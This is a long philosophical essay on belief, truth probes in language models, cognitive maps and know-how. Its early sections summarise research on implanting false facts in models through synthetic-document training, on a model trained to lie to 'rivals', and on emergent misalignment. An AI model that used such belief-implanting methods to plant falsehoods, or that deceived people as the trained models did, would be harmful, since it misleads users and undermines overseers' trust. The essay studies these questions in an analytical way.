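The direction (4, 2) classifies the first four statements correctly and the other four incorrectly. It mostly measures association, which matches truth only in statements without "not". If the researchers use all eight statements, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), the association cancels out, and the new direction (0, 2) classifies every statement correctly.

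For this reason, Marks and Tegmark trained some of their probes on statements together with their negations. They also showed that changing a model's activations along the probes' directions could make it treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi repeated the exercise at every layer of four models. In the 32-layer model they studied most closely, probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, like the direction (4, 2). In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled both kinds.

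Poulis and colleagues found other limits. Truth became readable later in the network for arithmetic and for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Probes trained on simple facts worked poorly on claims that took several steps to check. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the directions. A single direction from one layer therefore does not reliably show everything a model takes to be true.

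Negation is less of an obstacle than the early failures suggested. *Social Priors* (2026) used a method that separates truth from whether a sentence contains a negation. In one model, the resulting direction ranked every true statement above every false one, among both plain and negated statements. In each of 15 models, the direction ranked a random true statement above a random false one at least 94 per cent of the time.

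### What else the probe might be reading

A language model learns to predict text, so it must represent how likely sentences are. A probe trained to detect truth might therefore detect likelihood instead. Marks and Tegmark checked this by comparing each statement's truth with the probability that a model gave its text. The correlation was 0.85 for plain city statements but −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rated France the most likely country, although that makes the sentence false. A direction that ranks true statements above false ones in both sets must therefore represent more than the probability of the text.

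A truth probe could still be tracking what most people accept. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that these probes probably pick up the overlap between widely held beliefs and facts, because models learn by imitating human writing. Herrmann and Levinstein list similar properties that a probe might track, such as being both true and easy to check online. These alternatives are hard to rule out because researchers need uncontroversial statements to train a probe, and nearly all uncontroversial truths are widely believed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a probe can be accurate on new statements and still be detecting something that only correlates with truth. Well-known misconceptions would make a better test, provided that the model's training data also included the corrections.

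A probe can also lead to the opposite mistake, making it look as if a model has lost track of the truth when the truth can still be read from its activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed this with a game. The prompt contains a secret, either 0 or 1, and the model should give the right answer to an ally and the wrong one to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the secret from the model's activations during conversations with allies, then tested it on conversations with rivals.

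On one model that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe ranked a case where the secret was 1 above a case where it was 0 only 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give instead of the secret. With allies the two are always the same, so the probe could have learned either one. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that detects the intended answer will get the secret backwards. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it.

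A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, ranked the secrets perfectly from the same activations. This shows that the activations still contained the secret, but the second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the better labels. Because the prompt stated the secret, the probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu says the result concerns what researchers can decode, not what the model believes or uses.

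### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

After researchers edited the Eiffel Tower's location in a model, it was unclear whether the model believed the new location or only repeated it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed three measures of what they call belief depth. Generality is whether the model uses a claim in tasks that do not mention it. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the claim when challenged or told to think again. The third measure is whether the model's internal state for the claim resembles its state for things it learned in ordinary training.

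The researchers tested 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To measure generality, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. To measure robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and to answer from common sense, or had another model argue with it over four turns.

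They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 for each fact. The second was AlphaEdit, a recent method for editing weights directly. The third was training the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that all presupposed the fact.

Direct editing did badly throughout. The prompts led models to use the facts in other tasks, but the models often gave them up when challenged. Training on documents did best. Models trained this way used the facts in distantly related tasks, defended them in argument and kept them when told to reason for longer. Variety in the documents mattered, because paraphrases of a single description were nearly as good at getting a model to state the fact but much worse at getting it to use the fact elsewhere. This is good evidence that a model can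 repeat a claim without believing it.

Some false facts remained brittle even after training on documents. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used the law to solve physics problems, but when researchers asked it to find the error in a text stating the law, it identified the law as false. False facts took hold better when the original model had assigned them a higher probability, and that probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures. The inverse cube law probably remained brittle because much else the model had learned depends on the inverse square law, from the orbits of planets to worked examples in textbooks. The new documents contradicted this older material without removing it, so a question that drew on it could still produce the older answer.

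The internal evidence also depended on plausibility. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes to tell false claims in general from true ones, testing each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before then. Catching an implanted fact does not show that the model disbelieves it, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording.

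### Playing a character and accepting a prompt

A language model asked to speak as Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether role-playing changes what the model represents as true in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They used 15 historical characters and false statements that each character would have accepted. They scaled a truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also had the model assert each claim, replied that many experts disagree, and recorded how often it stood by the claim.

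Prompts made the models adopt the characters completely, but the probe's readings changed little. Sturgeon and colleagues also compared three kinds of training on a large Llama model. The first used examples of the character's answers, the second was a fuller training that included the character's reflections on itself, and the third used harmful material that causes "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training makes a model malicious on other subjects too.

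| Training | Rise in truth score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Fuller character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable, because it concerns different claims and its truth score covers false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities. Still, models that play a role equally well can differ greatly in how much the role affects the rest of their behavior. Role-play did somewhat affect the probe's readings, since false claims that the character would have accepted scored higher than those he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may be measuring how likely or coherent a statement is, and a claim that the Sun circles the Earth is more likely in a text by Aristotle.

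This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' earlier finding that a prompt could change how a truth probe classified most facts. But their prompts were meant to convince the model that a particular claim was true, while a character prompt mainly tells the model whose voice to use.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about invented facts, placing each fact in the marked part before its document. An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact and did not mention the prompt. On simple questions about facts that were new to the model, the share of answers that counted as belief rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

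The trained model gave way under pressure more often than models trained separately on each fact. But inside it, words such as "false" and "wrong" were no more prominent for these facts than for true ones, whereas in the original model they were much more prominent. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes. They also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt, but warn that this makes its answers weaker evidence, since it might have learned only to avoid mentioning its source.

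### Creeds, actors and conflicting conduct

These measures can be applied to people. A man who recites a creed every Sunday may believe it, or he may have learned the words as a child and never thought about them since. His recitation, like a model's answer to a direct question, does not show which. Generality measures whether the creed affects what he does during the week, which is better evidence of belief. How well he defends the creed is weaker evidence, because a good debater can defend a motion she rejects, and a shy believer may give in to the first confident opponent.

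An actor on stage shouts that the house is on fire and calls for water. Calling for water makes sense if there is a fire, so within the play her state is coherent and guides her behaviour. But she does not leave the theatre, because she also believes that she is in a play, and that belief governs everything she does outside the performance. A model prompted to speak as Aristotle is in much the same position. The comparison fits less well for the models with fuller character training, which defended most of their character's claims and reasoned from them. If an actor used her character's opinions to run her own life, people would eventually say that she had come to believe them.

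It is hardest to tell what someone believes when their words and actions disagree. A woman sincerely says that the dog next door is harmless, but she crosses the road whenever she sees it. She may not really believe what she says. She may believe it and be afraid anyway, or cross because she dislikes being barked at. We can't tell which from her behaviour alone, because it depends on her fears and wishes as well as her beliefs. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, look for such mismatches in language models by comparing the feature that a model reports as most important in a choice with the one that best explains its choices.

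Schwitzgebel would say that the woman partly believes the dog is harmless, and the same could be said of the model with the inverse cube law. A representationalist could answer that the woman and the model each have two conflicting states, one that guides what they say and another that guides what they do. Researchers might be able to find both states in the model and change them separately. If they could, "partly believes" would fairly summarize the model's behavior but wouldn't explain it.

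### What knowledge would still require

A state could meet all four standards and score highly on belief depth without being knowledge, because nobody can know something false. The model that had learned the wrong baking temperature used it, defended it and had an internal state for it much like those for real facts, but it is false that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F.

A true belief is not always knowledge. Slocum and colleagues also implanted true facts by training models on invented documents. They could have implanted the opposite claims in the same way, and whether the documents cited real, respected institutions or made-up ones had little effect on what a model believed. A model that acquires a true belief this way resembles the postman who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Much of what a model learns from ordinary text is better grounded, since many of the writers had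 checked what they wrote, and people gain a good deal of knowledge by trusting such writers. Yet Slocum and colleagues' probes could not distinguish a model's state for the most plausible implanted falsehoods from its state for facts it had learned in the normal way.

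## Maps, images and other non-sentential representations

Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Suppose roadworks block a postman's usual street, so he cuts through a yard he has never used and comes out facing the station. He could have worked out this route from stored sentences about which building is next to which, but a mental map would have made it much easier.

A theory of mental maps has to explain what makes something a map other than its appearance, since nobody expects to find literal drawings in the brain. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, define a format by the operations a system can perform on its vehicles, and warn that comparisons with printed words and paper maps can mislead. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, also looks at how a representation works, including how changing one part of it affects everything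 else it represents.

### Moving one town

Suppose that Brill is 4 km east of Ashby, Corley is 3 km north of Brill, and Denton is 3 km north of Ashby. A surveyor then discovers that Denton is actually 3 km south of Ashby. On a map, the only change needed is to move Denton's dot. In a list that gives the distance and direction between each pair of towns, three of the six sentences need editing.

| Sentence in the list | After the correction |
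| --- | --- |
| Brill is 4 km east of Ashby | No change |
| Corley is 3 km north of Brill | No change |
| Corley is 5 km north-east of Ashby | No change |
| Denton is 3 km north of Ashby | 3 km south |
| Denton is 4 km west of Corley | 7.2 km south-west |
| Denton is 5 km north-west of Brill | 5 km south-west |

With 50 towns the list would have 1,225 sentences, and moving one town would mean changing 49 of them. Someone could easily correct the sentence about Denton and Ashby but leave Denton 4 km west of Corley, and then no place would fit both descriptions. Nobody could draw a map with that mistake, because wherever Denton's dot goes, its position fixes its distance and direction from every other dot. Camp uses this automatic updating to distinguish a map from a set of sentences.

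The contrast depends on which sentences are in the list. Four sentences, each giving one town's grid reference, would also locate the towns, and changing one of them would move Denton. But a reader would have to work out from two references that Denton is south of Ashby, whereas on the map Denton's dot is already below Ashby's. Camp would allow that a computer or a brain can contain a map, provided that changing one relation between its parts automatically adjusts the others to match. A program that stores grid references and recalculates every distance when one of them changes seems to qualify.

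Other formats have the same advantage for different subjects. Female baboons track how families rank against each other and how females rank within each family. Camp has suggested that they use something like a family tree. If a female rises in rank, moving her in the tree changes her relation to all the others at once, while a list of sentences about who outranks whom would need many edits.

### Whether maps have the structure of propositions

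When Camp denies that maps are propositional, she means that they lack the structure of propositions. Theories of that structure disagree about much, but she finds four features that they share. The operation that builds a proposition is digital, meaning that it combines a few separate parts, usually one or two. It is universal, or nearly so, because it can join almost any subject to almost any description. It is asymmetrical, so "Bob loves Mary" differs from "Mary loves Bob". It is also recursive, because the result can become part of a larger proposition, such as "Ann thinks that Bob loves Mary".

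Camp sees little evidence of these features in maps. Putting a mark on a map can only mean that something is at a place, whereas a sentence can also describe a place as bankrupt or older than another. Each mark contributes to many spatial relations at once, instead of combining with one or two other marks. No mark applies to another the way "loves" applies to Bob and Mary. Maps are also poor at representing general claims. For example, a map cannot show that somebody in a red shirt is carrying a gun without giving that person a location.

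It is harder to say whether maps are recursive. Camp accepts that a computer map of a city probably contains another map if the user can open a building's icon to see a floor plan. A disease map may also have layers, using colour for the most common disease in each area, colour intensity for how common that disease is, and texture for how reliable the figures are. But she thinks this layering comes from what the marks mean, not from a rule for combining them, and concludes that maps are largely flat in structure.

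Blumson, in *Mental Maps*, argues that maps and languages have the same kind of structure. He is defending Fodor's systematicity argument against philosophers who say a mind that thought in maps would be just as systematic. Anyone who can understand a map with Collingwood east of Fitzroy (two suburbs of Melbourne) can understand one with Fitzroy east of Collingwood. Blumson agrees that maps are systematic, but says this is because they, like languages, have reusable parts and rules for combining them. A map of Sydney can be part of a map of New South Wales, of Australia or of the world. Contour lines follow a recursive rule. Once the reader knows the height of the smallest ring on a hill, each ring around it is one step lower than the ring just inside it, however many there are.

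David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson pointed out that one can cut a map into jigsaw pieces in countless ways, none of which gives the basic units. If so, a recursive rule would have no basic units to start from. The objection does not apply to contour lines, because they start from a marked height, but a shaded forest is harder to divide into basic units.

Camp accepts that many maps have rules that determine the meaning of the whole from its parts, and that these rules make the maps systematic, but she denies that all such rules are of one kind. She and Blumson can both be largely right, but if they are, Fodor's argument supports only the claim that representations are structured, without showing that they are built like sentences.

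Rescorla (2009), in *Cognitive maps and the language of thought*, uses computer models of navigation from robotics to argue against another view held by many philosophers, that reasoning needs a language-like medium. The robot assigns probabilities to possible maps and to its own possible positions, and revises them as sensor data arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to be in Ashby or Brill, and its camera would register a church tower 80 per cent of the time in Ashby and 20 per cent in Brill. If the camera registers one, the robot should raise its probability of being in Ashby to 0.8. This is a rational response to evidence, although the maps are geometric and contain no symbols for "not" or "if".

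*Allocentric navigation is computationally universal* proves a more general result about systems that navigate by a map of their surroundings. If such a system can also store a few distinguishable kinds of item at places on the map, it can in principle carry out any computation that a digital computer can. The items do not have to be language-like. These results show what maps could do, not that any animal reasons with them.

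Rescorla disagrees with Blumson about structure too, because blank space on a map carries information. If a road map omits Denton, the reader will conclude that there is no town there, whereas deleting every sentence about Denton from a list just leaves the reader with no information about the town. Camp finds this less decisive than Rescorla does, since a sketch of the way to a party can show one petrol station without implying that there are no others.

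### True maps and accurate pictures

A map that puts Denton in the wrong place is false, even if it has none of the structure of a sentence. The command "Shut the door" has the structure of a sentence but is neither true nor false. Whether a representation is structured like a sentence is therefore a separate question from whether its content can be true or false, and people who ask whether thought is "propositional" often confuse the two.

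Chalmers therefore counts map-like states as "generalized propositional attitudes". A mouse with a map-like representation of its surroundings takes them to be laid out in a certain way, much as a believer takes a proposition to be true. Chalmers would say the same of a bee sensing its environment. This does not conflict with Camp's argument, because Chalmers classifies states by their content, while Camp classifies representations by their structure. His term is useful for comparing what a mouse and a person take to be true, but it does not specify the format of their representations.

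Some philosophers doubt that truth is the right standard even for content. Tim Crane argues that pictures can be accurate but not true, because accuracy comes in degrees and truth does not. A map that puts Denton 50 metres too far west is accurate enough for a walker, but not for someone laying a pipe. Camp replies that people call maps true or false, usually with some purpose in mind, and that they often judge books by their accuracy too.

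Pictures are less like sentences than maps are. A map usually has a key, but no key gives the meaning of each patch of paint in a portrait. A slip of the brush can ruin the likeness if it falls at the corner of the mouth, though nobody would notice the same slip in the background.

Psychologists have looked for mental pictures by timing people. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of blocks and asked whether both showed the same object. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees of difference in orientation, as if they were turning one object in their heads. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues later asked people to memorise a map of an imaginary island. People took longer to imagine moving from one landmark to another when the landmarks were further apart.

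Zenon Pylyshyn objected that people know roughly how long it takes to look across a real scene, and may reproduce that delay whatever format their minds use. John Anderson argued in 1978 that timing experiments could never settle which format the mind uses on their own, because a theory that posits inner sentences can predict the same times if it adds suitable processes for using them. Evidence from inside the brain is valuable because response times depend on both the format and the process.

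### Cognitive maps in animals

In the early twentieth century, psychologists mostly explained a rat's route through a maze as a chain of responses that rewards had strengthened. Edward Tolman thought that rats also learned the layout, and in 1948 he called what they learned a cognitive map. In an earlier experiment with Charles Honzik, rats ran a maze every day for ten days without finding food, and still made many wrong turns. On the eleventh day they found food at the end, and the next day they made about as few errors as rats that had found food every day. They had therefore learned a lot about the maze without any reward, but they could have done this by remembering which turn led where, without having a map.

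Shortcuts are better evidence of mental maps. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to cross a round table and follow a winding alley to food. They then blocked the alley and opened 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. The most popular path, taken by 36 per cent of the rats, ended within a few inches of where the food had been. But a lamp near the food could have guided them, so they may not have worked out the direction from the route they knew.

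*Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022) recounts how the idea became a theory of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded 76 cells there as rats moved about a platform. Eight fired mainly when the rat was in one part of the platform. In an open enclosure, each of these "place cells" fires in its own region, whichever direction the animal enters from and whether or not the lights are on. Different cells have different regions, so an experimenter can often tell where the rat is from which cells are firing.

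In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in a neighbouring area, the entorhinal cortex. They recorded from rats searching for food in a large enclosure. Each grid cell fired at many places that formed a pattern of equal triangles across the floor, and the pattern persisted in the dark. Other cells respond to the direction of the animal's head or to the animal's distance from a wall.

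Two neighbouring place cells may respond to places far apart, so the cells are not laid out like a paper map. They do not behave much like words either, because a cell that fires in the corner of one room may fire somewhere else in another room, or not at all, while a word such as "corner" keeps its meaning.

Some animals may use something simpler than a map. Randy Gallistel has argued that desert ants represent distances and directions the way a map does. *Computation and cognitive maps* answers that ants sometimes violate symmetry, the rule that the distance between two places is the same in both directions. A network of remembered routes, each with its own length, can violate this rule.

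### Concepts and map readers

Schwartz and Fresco (2025) argue in *Mapping content* that cognitive maps are probably non-conceptual, citing evidence that these maps differ in structure from beliefs and desires. A non-conceptual state is one that an animal can be in without having the concepts people would use to describe the state's content. For example, a rat might represent a wall as two metres away without having the concept of a metre.

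A non-conceptual state could still play a part in reasoning. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck holds that the way a cup looks can be a person's reason for believing it is yellow, even if the experience is not conceptual. Schwartz and Fresco's argument is most convincing if all beliefs are structured like sentences. If the postman's beliefs about the town are themselves partly map-like, the difference in structure between maps and sentences does not distinguish cognitive maps from beliefs.

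In *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, Guest and Martin object to the way neuroscientists use the idea of a cognitive map. Someone with a paper map has to read it, and reading a map is the sort of intelligent activity that a theory of navigation should explain. If a rat steers by a map in its head, something must read that map, and that reader would need explaining too. The title comes from Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake cannot list a cake as an ingredient, even a small one. Guest and Martin add that "cognitive map" is often only another name for the hippocampus or for the ability to navigate. They think citing place cells does not help, because the way those cells fire also needs explaining.

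The complaint about names is fair. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* notes that "cognitive map" is commonly used for any mechanism for finding one's way, which makes it trivial that rats have them. But the regress is avoidable. Rescorla's robots have no inner reader, because a program specifies every step from the map to the robot's calculations. Guest and Martin's criticism shows that a theory of the rat's map still has to explain, among other things, how the animal matches the map to what it sees and plans a route.

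### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces in detail how a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses a map-like structure to determine where to end a line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens and cannot see how full a line is, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word will fit. If a 50-character line already has 42 characters, there is room for "tin." but not for "aluminum."

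Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between them. Ten recurring patterns of activity, which the researchers compare to place cells, each covered a stretch of the curve. One covered roughly 35 to 55 characters. When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly changed otherwise. When they replaced the state for 42 characters with the average state for another count, they could change whether the model ended the line.

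A circle shows why a curve is useful here. Suppose each character turns an arrow by 2 degrees, so a count of 45 points to 90 degrees and a line width of 50 points to 100 degrees. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying them number by number and adding the products. For arrows of length 1, the result peaks at 1 when they point the same way. If the model first turns the count's arrow by 10 degrees, the result is 1 when exactly five characters remain and only 0.5 when 35 remain. The same turn works for any line width, so one operation adjusts the comparison for every count, much as moving one dot on a map adjusts every distance to Denton.

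If the model stored each count as a single number, this comparison would multiply the count by the width, giving a product that kept growing as the line filled up. Fitting 150 counts along a straight line would also leave neighbouring counts very close together, unless the largest stored values were enormous. Gurnee and colleagues found parts of the attention step that rotate the curve for the current count to align it with the curve for the width, each with a different offset. One of these parts alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but together they could.

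A linear probe could still read the count almost perfectly from the activations. Someone who relied on the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

### A curve that may be idle

In September 2026, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues reported the reverse case in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Its activations for different numbers also formed a curve, but a single direction for each number was enough to control the comparison. The model copies the first number to the position of the second and adds the two vectors. Six neurons in one layer then handle particular ranges of numbers, and six in the next combine their results to determine which number is larger.

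To test this, the researchers took the part of the model's state that recorded the first number in one prompt and put it into another. For example, if the first prompt contains 60 and 10 and the second contains 3 and 10, a successful swap makes the model answer 3 to the second prompt, because it now treats the first number as the larger but still writes the number that is in its prompt. Holding the twelve neurons fixed greatly weakened the effect of these swaps.

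The results probably differ because the tasks differ. To find the larger of two numbers, the model only needs to know whether the first minus the second is positive, and one direction per number is enough for that. To end a line, the model must notice when two counts nearly match. Hindupur and colleagues studied one model on one task, and showed that the straight directions are sufficient but did not rule out other methods. They expect that tasks such as addition may make more use of curves.

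A system can therefore contain a structure without using it to perform the task. Qwen uses the information about the numbers, but the curve may play no part in the comparison, and a plot of the activations would not show whether it does.

The same doubt applies to the hippocampus. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues trained mice to run along a virtual corridor and lick for a reward at one spot. When the mice were elsewhere, the researchers used light to activate a few of the place cells that normally fire at that spot, and the mice tended to lick as if they had arrived. Place cells evidently influence what a mouse does, but a list of places with an instruction attached to each could produce the same behaviour. To show that a mouse uses the spatial relations in a map, experimenters would have to change where the mouse represents one place as being and find that its routes to that place from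 everywhere else change to match.

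## Knowing how to do something and knowing a thing directly

A mouse that licks at the right spot in a corridor has learned what to do there, whether or not it has a mental map. People also know how to do many things they cannot explain, as the postman does when he cycles over the cobbles. If his skill consists of truths he knows, a theory of how he represents the station's location might also cover his cycling. If his skill consists of something else, that theory leaves out much of what he knows.

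### Ryle's regress

Ryle's opponents held that people act skilfully because they consult truths they know. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that if this were so, nobody could ever begin to act skilfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Knowledge How* reconstructs several versions of his argument, one of which runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who does something skilfully uses their knowledge of how to do it.
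2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some truth.
3. To use their knowledge of a truth, a person must first consider that truth.
4. Considering a truth is also something people do, and they can do it well or badly.

Suppose the postman is cycling down a hill towards the cobbles. By the first three premises, he must consider some truth, such as that it is safer to brake before the cobbles than on them. He knows thousands of other truths, including recipes and the rules of chess, so picking this one takes skill. By the same premises, using that skill requires him to consider another truth, about which truths suit which situations, and picking that one takes skill too. Each choice requires another in this way, so he would reach the cobbles before he could brake. People do ride bicycles, so at least one premise must be false, and Ryle rejected the second.

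The third premise is easier to reject. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, using their knowledge that the door opens that way without stopping to consider it. One can also accept the third premise and deny that considering a truth always takes skill. A driver who brakes at a red light may simply find herself thinking that the light is red. Either reply stops the regress. The argument therefore refutes the view that skill requires consulting rules, which some scholars think was all Ryle was aiming at, but it does not show that skill is something other than knowledge of truths.

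Brian Weatherson and others have tried to revive the argument. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot is acting intelligently, even if she does it automatically. Using the right truth at the right moment seems to be intelligent in the same way, so perhaps it still requires know-how. Jason Stanley, the leading defender of the view Ryle attacked, replies that automatic mechanisms can select the right truth. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that Stanley cannot adequately explain skilful action by appealing to such mechanisms. The objection has some force, since experts differ from novices largely in which information affects what they do, and when. But Ryle has the same difficulty. The postman might brake expertly when he should have swerved, so if choosing which truth to use takes a further skill, choosing which skill to use seems to take one too.

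Julia Tanney thinks this exchange misreads Ryle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, she argues that inner states of grasping truths explain nothing, because one must still ask whether the person grasps the right truth in the right way. Her objection resembles the complaint that a map in a rat's head would need a reader, and both can be answered in the same way. If someone can specify each step from the stored information to the movement, no further act of grasping is needed.

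Ryle had another argument that does not depend on people consulting anything. In his 1945 address, a good chess player tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and still plays badly. Ryle also adapts a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, about a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, and still cannot see it. Adding more truths of the same kind will never help, because he lacks the ability to infer one truth from others.

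This is a good argument that not everything in a mind can be a stored truth. Fodor's theory already allows for that, since the process that derives B from "A or B" and "not A" is part of the machinery, not another stored sentence. But the argument leaves open whether a particular skill, such as riding a bicycle, consists of stored truths that the rider's machinery applies.

### Knowing a way to do it

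In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that skill does consist of such truths, a view philosophers call intellectualism. One of their arguments starts from grammar. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a truth that answers the question of where to find one. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same form, so it should mean that Hannah knows a truth that answers the question of how she could ride one. On their account, she knows how to ride if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride.

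However, grammar varies between languages. Italians say that someone "sa nuotare", literally "knows to swim", with no "how". In any case, the form of an English sentence is weak evidence about what is in a cyclist's head.

There is also an obvious counterexample. Hannah, who has never ridden a bicycle, watches John cycle past, and he correctly tells her that his way of riding is a way for her to ride too. She believes him, so she now knows that this way of riding is a way for her to ride, but she would still fall off if she tried.

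Stanley and Williamson reply that Hannah knows the right truth but does not grasp it in the right way. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, explains the idea with their example of a man who sees someone with burning trousers in a mirror that he mistakes for a window. He believes that "that man" has burning trousers but not yet that he himself does, although both beliefs are about the same person. Only the second belief would make him reach for water. Similarly, Hannah and John can know the same truth about riding, but only John grasps it under what Stanley and Williamson call a practical mode of presentation.

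Critics found this obscure, and some suspected that "practical" was just another word for knowing how. Carlotta Pavese has made it more precise by comparing a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task down into operations that the system can already perform. For example, a cyclist stays upright by steering towards the side on which the bicycle is falling. Hannah can memorise this rule as a sentence, while the postman has something corresponding to it that turns signals from his eyes and inner ear directly into arm movements. On this proposal, his knowledge and Hannah's have the same content but different formats.

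Pavese's version is clearer, but it also brings intellectualism closer to Ryle's view. Anyone who grasps a task in this way can perform it, so the account now explains skill partly in terms of ability. The two sides still disagree about whether the state behind the ability is also knowledge of a truth.

Cases of lucky belief might help to decide that. Yuri Cath describes Charlie, who learns to change a light bulb from a book that its author has filled with misleading instructions. By chance, he reads the one correct page. His belief about how to change a bulb is true only by luck, like a belief about the time based on a stopped clock that happens to be right, so it should not count as knowledge. Yet it seems natural to say that Charlie now knows how to change a bulb. Stanley replies that people are just as willing to credit lucky beliefs as knowledge when the question is not about how to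 do something. If a teacher hands out slips of paper with different cities on them, and one child gets "Vienna", we may say that this child knows the capital of Austria. People's intuitions about such cases vary, and a 2019 experiment gave mixed results.

### The pianist, the instructor and the wit

Stanley and Williamson also mention a master pianist who loses both arms in an accident. They say she still knows how to play even though she is no longer able to, which would mean that know-how is not ability. Ryle's defenders answer that she keeps a general ability and lacks only what she needs to exercise it, like a cyclist whose bicycle has been stolen.

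Barker adds that the case is an equal problem for Stanley and Williamson, because after the accident there is no way for her to play. They could say that she knows how she would play if she had hands, but in that sense she also still has the ability. This seems right, because she lost her arms but still has whatever patterns her brain stored over years of practice, and both theories can count those patterns as her know-how.

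A harder case for Ryle comes from a 2009 study in which John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright described a ski instructor called Pat to 190 people. Pat has taught stunts for twenty years, and some of his pupils have competed in the Olympics, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. In the study, 81 per cent of people said that Pat knows how to do the stunts but cannot do them.

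People who said that Pat knows how to do the stunts may have meant only that he knows how one does them. Bengson and Moffett tried to rule this out by comparing him with Albert, an unathletic scientist who has studied the mechanics of the stunts. They think Albert knows only how one does the stunts, while Pat knows how to do them. Barker replies that their account treats know-how as a state suited to guiding someone's action, so it applies to Albert too, because a skier could use what he knows. Pat's case doesn't help Stanley and Williamson either, because their definition requires him to know a way for himself to do the stunts. Barker concludes that both sides should accept that know-how, in the sense they care about, requires ability.

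Ability is not enough for know-how, however. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks her smoking will do it. Joe does not mind smoke, but he hates the way she taps the packet, without noticing, whenever she smokes. She reliably annoys him, but she does not know how to annoy him. The example suggests that know-how requires some understanding of what makes the action work.

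People can know how to do something without being able to put it into words. Ryle gives the example of a wit who can make good jokes and recognise bad ones but cannot explain how. Stanley answers with a boxer who can only act out his technique and say "This is the way I fight a southpaw", which does seem to state a truth he knows. People who catch balls for a living are a harder case, because they know how to catch but are wrong about how they do it. They believe that they watch the ball the whole way, but their eyes jump ahead to where it is going to be.

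Intellectualists who think of belief as a disposition can reply that these players also have a true belief about their method, because they are disposed to act like someone who wants to catch the ball and thinks the method will work. But this reply makes believing in a method very similar to being disposed to use it, and Ryle would have had little reason to object to that.

### Practising without remembering

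In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus and some surrounding tissue from both sides of the brain of Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. The operation relieved his epilepsy but left him unable to form new memories of facts and events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a five-pointed star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. He made ten attempts a day for three days. He strayed outside the lines about 30 times on his first attempt, but usually only a few times per attempt by the third day. On the second and third days, he did not remember having tried the task before.

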